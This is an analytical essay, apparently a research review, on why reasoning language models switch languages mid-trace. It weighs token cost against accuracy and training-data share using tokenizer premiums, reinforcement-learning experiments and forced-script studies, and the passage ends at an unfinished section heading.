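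To test whether switching affects the answer, Li, Xin and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from switching. At each step they set the probability of every token in the unwanted language to zero, so the model had to choose its best option in the permitted language. With Chinese prompts on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017). The paper gives no trace lengths for this condition, so we can't tell whether blocking the switches made the reasoning longer.

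Part of the drop may also come from the method, since the researchers acknowledge that a hard ban on some tokens can itself reduce performance. When the model is about to write "undefined", the ban forces it to use less likely wording and continue the answer from there.

On the Gaokao questions, by contrast, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. These were also the questions where Chinese prompts produced much shorter answers than English prompts. When the model switched into English, it was leaving the language that gave more accurate and shorter answers on this kind of problem. The switching therefore looks more like a general habit than a way to improve accuracy or save tokens.

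The researchers then examined individual switches, including some they had forced on the model. They generated answers with and without a switch at a given point, and called the switch beneficial if only the switched version was correct, harmful if only the unswitched version was, and neutral if the outcome was the same. About 80% of the cases from MATH-500 and 76% of those from Gaokao were neutral. Accuracy can still encourage switching on average, but it doesn't explain most individual switches.

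They trained a probe on this data, a small network that predicts from the main model's internal activations whether a switch will help. During generation, they used it to block switches it predicted would hurt and force ones it predicted would help. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao, averaged over five random splits of the data. The Gaokao test sets had only about 24 problems each, so the gain there is less than one more correct answer per test.

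The probe's training labels depended partly on token counts. If the answer became much longer without the switch, the researchers treated the switch as more likely to have helped. This assumes that a good switch shortens the reasoning, so the probe's success isn't evidence that it does. But to create those labels, the researchers must have had answer lengths with and without each switch. Publishing the average difference would show whether switches shorten what follows.

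The paper explains the probe's helpful choices in terms of meaning. In one case the probe replaced 表达式 ("expression") with "notation", which matched a word the model had used in the previous sentence. In another it changed the Chinese word for "elegant" to English, which the researchers attributed to Chinese speakers finding it immodest to call their own solution elegant. The paper does not mention tokens in either case.

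### Mixing during reinforcement learning

Li, Xin and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning encourages mixing because mixed traces earn higher rewards. They gave English problems from MATH-500 to versions of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of its training.

| Training step | Mixed outputs | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
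| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Mixed outputs scored higher at the first four stages, and GRPO would then make mixing more common. The trend is striking, but each row probably covers only 64 outputs, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/64. At step 1,200, only nine of them would have been in one language, and the reversal in that row depends on half a mark.

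The averages are possible with 64 outputs only if some earned half marks, so the score isn't simply accuracy. The paper describes comparing outputs within groups, but its reported differences match a comparison with the average of all outputs at each step. Mixed outputs may therefore have scored higher partly because they occurred on easier problems.

*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training and reports that its accuracy on all 500 problems fell from 83.8% at step 400 to 81.8% at step 2,400. Over the same period, mixing rose from about two-thirds of the small sample to all of it. If mixing substantially improved the model's reasoning, accuracy should have risen too.

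The training reward was based on correct answers and format, with no explicit length penalty. But training cut outputs off at 3,584 tokens, and other researchers found that the starting model averaged around 10,000 tokens on their benchmarks, so the limit worked much like a length penalty. This may be the closest published case to the missing experiment on whether pressure for brevity increases switching. But the model used the Qwen tokenizer, so writing in Chinese would hardly have helped it stay under the limit.

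Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, developed the recipe that Tina-Open-RS1 follows and applied it to the same starting model with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Average output length fell from near 4,000 tokens to about 3,000 in the first 100 steps. After step 200, outputs grew longer again and began to include unreadable text and languages other than English. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from a peak of 84% to 80%. If the model had been switching languages to save tokens, the other languages should have appeared while its outputs were getting shorter.

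In a later run, Dang and Ngo gave shorter correct answers a higher reward and told the model to reply only in English. Mixed-language text still appeared after 200 steps, as it had in a run on the same problems without either change. This comparison is weak evidence about whether the model switches languages to save tokens, because they don't report how often mixed text appeared, and if the model did switch for that reason, the reward would encourage switching while the instruction discouraged it.

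### The missing count

The direct test is still to translate the switched passages back and count both versions. If $x_i$ is a switched passage and $x_i'$ is its translation into the surrounding language, the total saving in a trace is

$$S=\sum_i\bigl(N_T(x_i')-N_T(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $N_T$ counts tokens under the model's own tokenizer. "Undefined" would contribute +1. A switch to a wordier phrase would contribute a negative number.

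No published study appears to report whether the switches inside mixed traces save tokens. Lin and Jurgens built the largest recent collection of mixed traces, with 14,000 traces from 17 models in 23 languages. They measured how often the language changed and how evenly the languages were balanced, but not how many tokens the switched passages would have taken without the switch. They found that switches often occur when a model quotes part of the prompt or translates it into a more widely used language. Translating the question usually adds tokens, because the prompt already contains the original, although reasoning in the new language might then be shorter.

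Other projects have produced matching pairs of passages, but for different purposes. Lin and Jurgens replaced random steps of English traces with machine translations to create training data. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) did the same with 30% of the steps in each trace. The tokens in such pairs would be easy to count, but the counts would not show whether models switch where it saves tokens, because the researchers chose where to switch. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is a protocol for a paired study of the effect of assigning a language to the trace, so it does not address what a spontaneous switch saves either.

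The traces needed for a proper count already exist or would be easy to generate. QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese MATH-500 problems contain about 3,600 switches, or roughly 1,800 passages, and Li, Xin and colleagues have released their code. Translating the passages would be harder. A translator who condenses or pads the text would distort a comparison in which the typical difference may be a single token. As a safeguard, researchers could block the switch, let the model finish the phrase in the original language, and count that version's tokens too. They would also need to tokenise each version in its full context, because a tokeniser may split an English word differently when it follows a Chinese character instead of a space.

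A positive total would not show that the model switches to save tokens, because random Chinese sentences would probably also take slightly fewer tokens in English with a Qwen tokenizer. The researchers should therefore also translate passages where the model did not switch into the other language and calculate how many tokens a switch would have saved. If the model switches to save tokens, the passages it switched should save clearly more than the ones it didn't. Savings that are about the same would mean it switches for some other reason.

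## Do models ever switch to scripts that cost more tokens?

Models seem to switch to scripts that need more tokens, although the reported cases are all less clear than they first look. Users saw OpenAI's o1 switch from English to Persian, Hindi and Thai, all of which need far more tokens than English. Researchers have since found traces mostly in Chinese where English would usually have needed fewer tokens, and some Persian and Spanish in the reasoning on Arabic questions.

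A direct token saving cannot explain a switch to a script that needs more tokens. If Hindi needs 1.6 times as many tokens as English, a step that takes 20 tokens in English takes 32 in Hindi, so a length penalty would discourage the switch. With a penalty of 0.01 per token and a KL strength of 0.04, the formula Clark and colleagues derived implies that the 12 extra tokens cut the odds of the Hindi wording to about a twentieth of what they were.

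Whether a script takes more tokens depends on the language the model switches from. A switch from Thai to Chinese can save tokens even if English would have saved more. Such a switch is consistent with some pressure to save tokens, but not with the model picking the language that uses the fewest.

### o1 in Persian, Hindi and Thai

o1 is a closed model, but the o200k tokenizer it presumably used is public. By Serval's count, Hindi needs about 1.6 times as many tokens as English under it. For Thai, Singkul (2026), in *The Vocabulary Tax*, found a ratio of 1.84 on a set of 1,000 parallel sentences.

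Neither source lists a Persian premium for o200k, but we can estimate one. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the announcement that introduced the tokenizer, gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. The table compares some of them with Serval's premiums on news articles.

| Language | Tokens in the greeting | Relative to English | Premium on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
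| Chinese | 24 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Arabic | 26 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| German | 29 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 31 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Persian | 32 | 1.33 | about 1.4 to 1.8 (estimate) |

For the seven non-English languages in both sources, premiums on news articles are 8% to 32% higher than the ratios for the greeting. If Persian follows the same pattern, its premium on ordinary prose is about 1.4 to 1.8. A 20-token English sentence would then take roughly 29 to 35 tokens in Persian and 37 in Thai.

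The conclusion holds even if o1 didn't use o200k. Under the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Hindi and Thai need four to five times as many tokens as English, and the Persian greeting took 61 tokens, compared with 27 in English. With that older tokenizer, these switches would have used even more tokens.

The reports are weak evidence because users saw only a summary of the reasoning. TechSpot mentions Persian but doesn't quote any, so we can't compare its token count with that of an English translation. If o1 did write whole sentences in these languages in the middle of English reasoning, it almost certainly used more tokens than it needed to.

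### Chinese after Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts

Better evidence comes from the Code-Switched Reasoning corpus (CORE), which Lin and Jurgens built from the traces of 17 models. They used half of the traces to develop a classification of switching behaviour, and the other half, about 7,000 traces from prompts in languages other than English, to measure that behaviour.

A Qwen model first identified the traces that contained more than one language. Language-identification software then labelled each word, and Lin and Jurgens treated the language with the most words as the trace's dominant, or matrix, language. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to traces that were mostly Chinese, mixed with the prompt's language. Most other prompt languages led to traces dominated by English.

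The method counts words rather than the model's own tokens, so a trace with a narrow majority of Chinese words could still have more tokens in Thai. The word labels were 93% accurate on 140 validation traces, but the prompts for those traces were in seven languages, which included Hindi but not Arabic or Thai.

Saving tokens can explain the choice of Chinese only if Chinese takes fewer tokens than English under these models' tokenizers. The next table shows estimates of how many tokens a model would save on prose by switching from the prompt's language. Each cell lists the saving from switching to Chinese, then the saving from switching to English. The Thai figures use Singkul's ratios and the others use Serval's.

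| Tokenizer | Models in CORE | From Arabic | From Hindi | From Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 44% / 41% | 67% / 66% | unknown |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B and four R1 distilled models | 38% / 40% | 77% / 78% | 56% / 58% |
| Llama 3 | two R1 distilled models, Nemotron-Nano | 24% / 42% | 50% / 62% | 36% / 51% |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 4B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 28% / 34% | 19% / 25% | 29% / 35% |
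| Tekken | Magistral Small | −8% / 23% | 24% / 46% | 37% / 55% |

The table covers 12 of the 17 models, on the assumption that Magistral Small uses Tekken, as Mistral's other recent models do. The Chinese and Thai figures come from different collections of text, so small differences between them mean little.

Switching to Chinese saves tokens in every measured combination except Arabic with Tekken, where Chinese needs about 8% more tokens. But switching to English saves more under every tokenizer except DeepSeek's. Suppose a passage takes 100 tokens in English. With Llama 3's tokenizer, it takes 204 in Thai and 131 in Chinese, so a model would save 73 tokens by switching from Thai to Chinese and 104 by switching to English. With Qwen's tokenizer, the passage takes 236 tokens in Thai and 103 in Chinese, only three more than in English.

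How well token counts explain the switch from Thai to Chinese depends on which models wrote the Chinese. If most of it came from models with Qwen's tokenizer, token counts can explain why they switched out of Thai but explain almost nothing about why they switched to Chinese rather than English. If much of it came from the Llama-based models, they switched to a language that takes clearly more tokens than English. Lin and Jurgens group this result by prompt language, not by model, so their published result doesn't help settle the question, though the corpus could.

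There is a second problem for token cost, which does not depend on the exact premiums. Once a model leaves the prompt's language, the cost of Chinese relative to English is

$$\frac{P_T(\mathrm{zh})/P_T(\ell)}{P_T(\mathrm{en})/P_T(\ell)}=P_T(\mathrm{zh})$$

where $\ell$ is the prompt's language, $T$ is the tokenizer and the premium of English is 1 by definition. The prompt's language cancels out. A model that always chose the cheaper of the two would therefore go to the same one from Thai as from Bengali or Swahili. In CORE the usual destination differs between prompt languages, and a fixed difference in price cannot produce that on its own.

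A different mix of models could produce this pattern, because not every model answered every set of questions in CORE. For example, the traces for UniMoral, a set of moral-reasoning questions, came from Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, while other sets used other models. If models that tend to switch to Chinese answered more of the Thai prompts than of the Bengali ones, the pattern could appear even if each model always switched to the same language. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a breakdown by model would be needed to exclude it.

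In a later experiment on three models and their fine-tuned variants, Lin and Jurgens also examined how a trace's matrix language related to correctness. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when English dominated the trace as when the prompt's language did. This is only an association, but it suggests another reason for a model to switch out of a language such as Hindi. It does not explain a preference for Chinese over English, because the comparison was between English and the prompt's language.

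### Persian and Spanish after Arabic prompts

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that two of the distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, each mixed four languages on logic puzzles in Arabic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version used Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version used Arabic, English, Spanish and Chinese.

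The effect of switching to Spanish is easier to estimate. Serval measured Qwen3's tokenizer, under which Spanish takes 1.45 times as many tokens as English and Arabic takes 1.66 times as many. Switching from Arabic to Spanish would therefore save about 13% of tokens, while switching from English to Spanish would add 45%. The Qwen version uses the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, but the results should be nearly the same, because the two tokenizers produced identical tokens for all 1,000 test texts in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026).

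The published figures don't show which of these happened, because they give each language's share of the lines in a trace but not the order of the languages. Either way, Spanish was a poor choice for saving tokens, since English, which the model was already using in the same traces, would have used far fewer.

Persian is harder to judge because its token premium under Llama 3's tokenizer is uncertain. The two languages with the closest scripts have very different premiums under that tokenizer, 1.73 for Arabic and 3.13 for Urdu, so Persian could take fewer tokens than Arabic or considerably more. It is very unlikely to take fewer than English, so the Persian lines probably used more tokens than English ones would have.

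Some of these lines may not have been in Persian or Spanish. The researchers ran fastText, a program that guesses what language a text is in, on each line separately and marked guesses with less than 50% confidence as unknown. Persian has only four letters that Arabic lacks, so a short line with a name and a few words could easily look like either, and a short line in Latin letters could just as easily look like English or Spanish. Reading a sample of the lines would show how common such errors are.

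### Possible defences of token cost

Someone who believes that models switch to save tokens could most reasonably reply to these cases that a language's token premium is an average, and a particular phrase can take fewer tokens than the average suggests. For example, OpenAI's greeting takes 24 tokens in both Chinese and English, even though Chinese needs 26% more tokens on news articles. The Russian greeting takes only 23, but it says slightly less, with "a new language model" in place of "a new type of language model".

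This reply works better for some languages than for others. Most common English words already take a single token, so switching languages can save tokens only on rare words or longer phrases. With Qwen's tokenizer, even those are unlikely to take fewer tokens in Indic languages. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 averages 4.7 characters per token in English and only 0.7 to 1.1 in the four Indic languages it tested. At those rates, a 10-token English phrase has about 47 characters, and an Indic translation would have to be 11 characters or shorter to avoid using more tokens.

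Under o200k the gap is much smaller, so an occasional Hindi or Persian phrase could have saved o1 a token or two. That might explain switches of a single word, but it doesn't explain whole sentences well, because phrases that take fewer tokens tend to be offset by phrases that take more.

Rare switches might also be accidents of sampling, since a model that samples its tokens will sometimes pick an unlikely one. If every token had a one-in-a-million chance of being Persian, about 1% of traces with 10,000 tokens would contain a Persian token. Once one appears, more Persian becomes more likely, because text usually continues in the language it is already in. With as many users as o1 had, even switches this rare could easily lead to a few screenshots.

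Chance is a plausible explanation for the o1 reports, but it doesn't work as well for the distilled models. The researchers sampled from those with a top-p setting of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total probability. A one-in-a-million token would almost never be among them. Chance is also a bad explanation for CORE, where the same preference for Chinese recurs across prompts in three languages. If a switch did happen by chance, it isn't a counterexample to the idea that models switch to save tokens, but that idea doesn't explain it either.

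Shared script could explain switches from Arabic to Persian without reference to token counts. The two languages share most of their letters and many words, so some of the same tokens occur in both, and a model could switch after a shared word. The Qwen version could likewise have switched to Spanish from English, which was already in its traces. Lin and Jurgens cite earlier work that found more switching between similar languages, which fits this explanation, but their own results differ, since Arabic, Hindi and Thai don't share a script with Chinese. Shared script also doesn't explain o1's reported switch from English to Persian.

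Finally, switching to a language that needs more tokens could still shorten the trace if the model reasons more briefly in that language. R1's Hindi traces, for example, were slightly shorter than its English ones, even though Hindi needs many more tokens for the same content. If half of an o1 trace is mathematical notation, writing the prose in Hindi would make the trace about 30% longer, so o1 would have to cut the content by about 23% to offset the increase. That is possible if the model stays in Hindi for the rest of the trace, but much less likely if it returns to English after a sentence or two.

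### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that every switch saves tokens is untenable. For it to be true, all the reports of o1 writing Persian, Hindi and Thai would have to be false, or every one of those passages would have to be an exception, since these languages take far more tokens than English on average. Accidents of sampling, which happen in any model that samples its output, could also never lead to a switch that adds tokens. The claim that models switch to whichever language takes the fewest tokens is hardly more tenable, because English took fewer tokens than Chinese under most of the tokenizers in CORE and fewer than Spanish in the Qwen version's traces.

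Saving tokens may still be one influence among several. Switching from Arabic, Hindi or Thai to English or Chinese nearly always saves tokens, often more than a third on prose, so pressure to be brief could favor switching. Other influences could then determine which language the model switches to, and occasionally lead it to one that needs more tokens.

The weaker claim is harder to test because no single switch can refute it, but it can be tested by comparing how often models choose each language. The distilled models allow one such comparison. DeepSeek trained the Llama and Qwen versions on the same kind of R1 output, but Chinese takes 31% more tokens than English with Llama 3's tokenizer and only 3% more with Qwen's. If saving tokens has a noticeable influence, the Qwen versions should choose Chinese over English more often on the same Thai and Hindi prompts. They might also do so because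 the Qwen base models probably saw more Chinese text before DeepSeek trained them. But if the Llama versions chose Chinese just as often, it would be hard to argue that token count has much effect on the choice.

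## Does accuracy or training-data share predict the direction of switching better than token cost?

Accuracy and training-data share predict the direction of switching somewhat better than token cost, but neither predicts every case. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that keep the tokenizer and languages the same and change something else, such as problem difficulty. In several of these comparisons, the language of the reasoning changed a lot even though each language's token cost stayed the same.

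### Why the explanations are hard to separate

A language that is common in a model's training data usually needs fewer tokens, because it gets more of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model also usually makes fewer mistakes in that language, because it was trained on more reasoning in it, and is more likely to write in it whether or not that helps. Token count, accuracy and training-data share therefore all predict a switch from Thai to English.

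Accuracy can also depend partly on token count. If a limit on output length cuts off more Thai traces than English ones, Thai will look less accurate simply because it takes more tokens.

One way around this is to give the model a finished trace instead of having it write one. Zhao and colleagues translated Swahili and Telugu traces into English and gave them to a model answering questions in other languages. The model usually answered more accurately with the English version than with the original. This suggests that models use English reasoning better even when it doesn't have to fit under a limit, although the translation may also have corrected some errors in the traces.

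### Harder problems in the same language

In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small open models on maths problems in languages other than English. They used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, and the revised version also covers Thai. A correct answer earned the full reward whatever language the reasoning was in. To measure drift, they calculated the share of words in each solution, excluding formulas, that were in the prompt's language.

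One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Korean problems, first on GSM8K alone and then on GSM8K plus harder problems from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection. For comparison, the model was also trained to imitate Korean solutions to the same problems, without reinforcement learning.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words, GSM8K | MATH-500 accuracy | Korean words, MATH-500 |
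|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSM8K only | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, with harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Imitation, GSM8K only | 40.9% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 94.2% |
| Imitation, with harder problems | 42.5% | 96.8% | 30.9% | 94.5% |

With the harder problems, GRPO almost eliminated Korean, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by nearly 20 points. The prompts were still in Korean and the tokenizer was the same, so each Korean sentence took as many tokens as before. The imitation runs show that hard problems alone did not cause the switch. The model abandoned Korean only when training rewarded correct answers and did not restrict the language.

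Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. In the first version of the study, the GSM8K-only run lasted 1,000 steps and the run with harder problems lasted 2,000. After 1,000 steps, the run with harder problems still had 89% Korean words on GSM8K and 69% on MATH-500, compared with 94% and 88% for the GSM8K-only run. With equal training, the harder problems had a noticeable but much smaller effect.

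An example from the GSM8K training shows how a model can drift. On a Korean question about two brothers' ages, Qwen wrote one solution in Korean and another in English. Both reached the right answer, 32, and both earned the full reward. Such a reward favours English only if English solutions are correct more often. Suppose the model picks one language for each trace. Let $q$ be the share of traces in English, $a_{\mathrm{en}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{ko}}$ the accuracy in each language, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of an English trace is then about

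$$(1-q)\,\frac{a_{\mathrm{en}}-a_{\mathrm{ko}}}{\sigma}$$

Before training, Qwen solved 73.9% of the GSM8K problems in English and 38.7% in Korean. If English and Korean traces had those same accuracy rates, and 5% of traces were in English, an English trace would have an average advantage of about 0.68 and a Korean trace about −0.04. The advantage formula doesn't include token counts, so they matter only if they affect accuracy. But training can reinforce English only when the model samples it, so a model that almost never produces English traces will shift toward English slowly, even if English is much more accurate.

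### Could longer traces explain the result?

Token cost may still have mattered in the Korean experiment, because harder problems need longer traces and Korean traces may have reached the output limit more often than English ones. This can't be checked because Park and colleagues report neither an output limit nor the lengths of the traces, and say only that they slightly modified the SimpleRL settings.

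An output limit explains the switch much less well for Ukrainian. Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on only the Ukrainian version of GSM8K, and the share of Ukrainian words fell from about 98% to 0.3%. Solutions to these grade-school problems usually take a few hundred tokens, so an output limit would rarely cut them off. Most of the drop in Ukrainian came between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. Over the whole run, accuracy on the Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%.

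Keeping the model in Ukrainian reduced that gain. Park and colleagues tried three methods. Two rewarded the model for staying in the prompt's language, and the third discarded traces with at least half of their words in English and sampled new ones. They kept 82% to 88% of the words in Ukrainian, but accuracy ended at 62% to 64%.

Results for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also suggest that the gain came from applying the English reasoning it already had to Chinese problems. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 35.8% of the GSM8K problems only when they were in English and 3.1% only when they were in Chinese. After training on Chinese problems, it wrote almost no Chinese, and the share it solved only when the problems were in English fell to 9.9%.

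### Ukrainian and Thai under two tokenizers

Llama abandoned Ukrainian but kept Thai, whereas Qwen did the reverse. If token count determined which languages a model abandoned, each model should have abandoned the languages that need the most tokens. The next table compares these and other runs on GSM8K. The "English lead" is how many points more accurate the model was, before training, on English prompts than on prompts in the other language.

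| Model | Prompt language | English lead (points) | Tokens relative to English | Words in prompt language after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 1.5B | Korean | 4 | – | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Chinese | 12 | 1.03 | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 18 | 1.31 | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 26 | about 1.9 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 33 | – | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Korean | 35 | – | 94% |
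| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 39 | about 2.9 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Chinese | 45 | 1.89 | 0.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Korean | 64 | – | 14% |
| Llama | Thai | – | 2.04 | kept |
| Qwen | Thai | – | 2.36 | lost |

HyperCLOVA X is a model trained on a large amount of Korean. The table leaves out OLMo's Ukrainian run because its published word share and the change in that share are identical to those for Chinese, which may be a copying error. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

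Churchill and Skiena measured OLMo's token ratio for Chinese, Serval the other two Chinese ratios, and Singkul the Thai ratios. The Ukrainian ratios are Ovcharov's counts on news text (2.32 tokens per word for Llama 3.3 and 3.62 for Qwen3) divided by about 1.23 tokens per word for English. Ovcharov also counted fewer tokens for Llama 3.3 than for Qwen3 on legal and encyclopedic text. These figures should apply to the models Park and colleagues trained, because *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* found that Llama 3.1 and 3.2 produce identical tokens, as do Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

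Token cost incorrectly predicts most of this pattern. Thai needs more tokens than Ukrainian under Llama's tokenizer, yet Llama kept Thai and lost Ukrainian. Ukrainian needs far more tokens under Qwen's tokenizer than under Llama's, yet only Qwen kept it. Only the comparison of Thai across the two models fits, since Thai needs more tokens under Qwen's tokenizer and Qwen lost it.

If the Ukrainian figure is right, Qwen also kept the one of its two languages that needs more tokens. But that figure is a ratio of tokens per word. If Ukrainian needs 20% fewer words than English, the same text takes about 2.35 times as many tokens in Ukrainian as in English under Qwen's tokenizer, which is the same ratio as for Thai. Token counts then couldn't predict which of the two languages Qwen would keep. The same correction lowers Llama's ratio for Ukrainian to about 1.5, which strengthens the contrast with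 Thai.

A model's accuracy lead in English predicts switching better, but it also fails for Ukrainian. Llama was 26 points more accurate in English than in Ukrainian and 33 points more accurate than in Korean, yet it switched away from Ukrainian and mostly stayed in Korean. Qwen's gap between English and Ukrainian was larger, at 39 points, but it still wrote 99% of its words in Ukrainian.

We can compare the two predictors by pairing every run that lost its language with every run that kept it. English's accuracy lead was larger in the run that lost its language in 15 of 18 pairs, and the token ratio was larger in that run in 7 of 12. Among the five runs with both figures, the counts are 5 of 6 pairs for accuracy and 4 of 6 for the token ratio, a difference of one pair, so these results favour accuracy only slightly.

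Training-data share is harder to test because the amounts of Thai and Ukrainian in Llama's and Qwen's training data are unknown. Park and colleagues argue that models abandon a language more readily the less of it their training data contained. Their Llama results fit this claim, with little change in Chinese, some in Korean and a near-total loss of Ukrainian, but Qwen's Ukrainian result does not. Meta names Thai but not Ukrainian among the languages Llama 3.2 officially supports, which would explain why Llama kept Thai. But Alibaba also names Thai and not Ukrainian when it lists examples of Qwen2.5's languages, and Qwen kept Ukrainian rather than Thai.

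### What a sampling setting changed

Park and colleagues also found that sampling settings can determine whether a model abandons a language. Llama ended up with 0.3% Ukrainian words at the default settings, but kept about 82% with top-p at 0.8, which excludes less probable tokens. They presumably used this setting to sample traces during training, since more cautious sampling would be unlikely to restore Ukrainian in a model that already wrote almost entirely in English.

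This change didn't affect the token cost of Ukrainian or Llama's initial skill in English, but it probably changed how often Llama used English. Before training, Llama answered Ukrainian problems almost entirely in Ukrainian, so English openings were unlikely, and a stricter cut-off would have removed many of them. Training then had few English traces to reinforce.

The result doesn't favour accuracy over token cost, because training can't reward English for being more accurate or using fewer tokens if the model never samples it. But it may explain the exceptions in the table. Qwen may have kept Ukrainian, despite being much better in English, because it rarely tried English on Ukrainian problems. Counting English traces in the first few training steps would test this.

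### More mixing after distillation and on harder subjects

Fine-tuning provides another comparison with the tokenizer held fixed. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* tested reasoning models on logic puzzles in six languages and on exam questions in 15. It measured mixing by the entropy of the languages used:

$$H=-\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \ln p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of lines in language $\ell$. The entropy is zero if every line is in English and 0.69 if half are in English and half in Chinese.

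On the logic puzzles, the distilled models mixed languages more than the models DeepSeek built them from. Average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.17 to 0.26 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.10 to 0.18 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Each pair shares a tokenizer, so differences in how many tokens the languages need can't explain the increase.

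The distilled models also had no reinforcement learning of their own that could have rewarded short or correct traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the samples, so the models probably weren't just copying mixed text. More likely, they learned to associate long reasoning with English and Chinese, and then switched to those languages on prompts in Arabic or French. Distillation also taught them to write longer traces, which gave them more opportunities to switch.

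Mixing also increased with difficulty. For the distilled Llama model, entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.27 and then 0.35. The languages and tokenizers were the same at every level. Harder mathematics also probably contains more notation, which would leave less prose where switching languages could save tokens.

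However, entropy is an imperfect measure of switching. If a model answers a Hindi prompt entirely in English, the entropy is zero, even though the model has switched completely. The paper also describes averaging the language shares over a whole dataset before calculating entropy, so a set with half its traces in Hindi and half in English would score the same as a set in which every trace mixed the two equally. The language detector labelled lines that were mostly symbols as "unknown". If those lines counted as a separate language, college mathematics would look more mixed partly because it has more formulas.

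### What happens when researchers force a script

The same study measured how the script of the reasoning affects accuracy. While a distilled model wrote its trace, the researchers set the probability of every token in other scripts to zero, but they left the final answer unrestricted. The table shows average accuracy on the logic puzzles for three models, one based on Llama and two on Qwen.

| Prompt language | No restriction | Latin only | Han only | Prompt's own script |
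|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 59% | 39% | 5% |
| Arabic | 31% | 45% | 41% | 29% |
| Japanese | 32% | 53% | 31% | 33% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 57% | Latin |
| French | 70% | 71% | 51% | Latin |
| Chinese | 66% | 56% | 65% | Han |

For Hindi prompts, Latin script raised accuracy by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest gain was from 32% to 46%, a relative increase of 44%, and the largest was from 33% to 71%, a relative increase of 115%.

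Two languages can need almost the same number of tokens and still differ greatly in how well a model reasons in them. The clearest evidence comes from forcing models to reason in Han script on English prompts. Under Qwen's tokenizer, Chinese needs only about 3% more tokens than English, yet the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 85% in Latin script to 46% in Han, and the 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 81% to 64%.

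Accuracy also predicts fairly well which prompts lead to mixing. The models mostly stayed in English on English prompts and in Chinese on Chinese prompts, where the prompt's own script gave the highest accuracy. They mixed in English or Chinese on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, where Latin script would have improved accuracy. French fits less well, because the models also mixed languages on French prompts. Switching from French to English doesn't change the script, so this test can't show whether it would have improved accuracy.

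The very low accuracy in Devanagari, Hindi's script, could partly reflect token cost, since some traces may have run out of tokens. But Hindi needs far fewer tokens under Llama's tokenizer than under Qwen's, and the Llama model still solved only 3% of the puzzles in Devanagari, compared with 5% and 6% for the Qwen models. Banning tokens can also disrupt a model's reasoning, as it may have done when researchers blocked QwQ's switches. This effect seems small when the ban matches what the model would write anyway, since restricting English prompts to Latin script lowered accuracy by only one point.

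The models did not always choose the script in which they were most accurate. They solved 35% of the Hindi puzzles with no script restriction, but 59% in Latin script. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could use only Arabic and Han, but 35% when it could use any script. If accuracy guided these models directly, they would have chosen the scripts that produced the higher scores. A learned habit explains this better, particularly as nobody had rewarded the distilled models for solving puzzles in Arabic or Hindi.

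The study also found that, for Hindi prompts, the Llama model's hidden layers favoured Latin-script tokens until the last few layers. The share of Latin script rose in both the hidden layers and the written trace as the problems got harder.

### Which language a model falls back on

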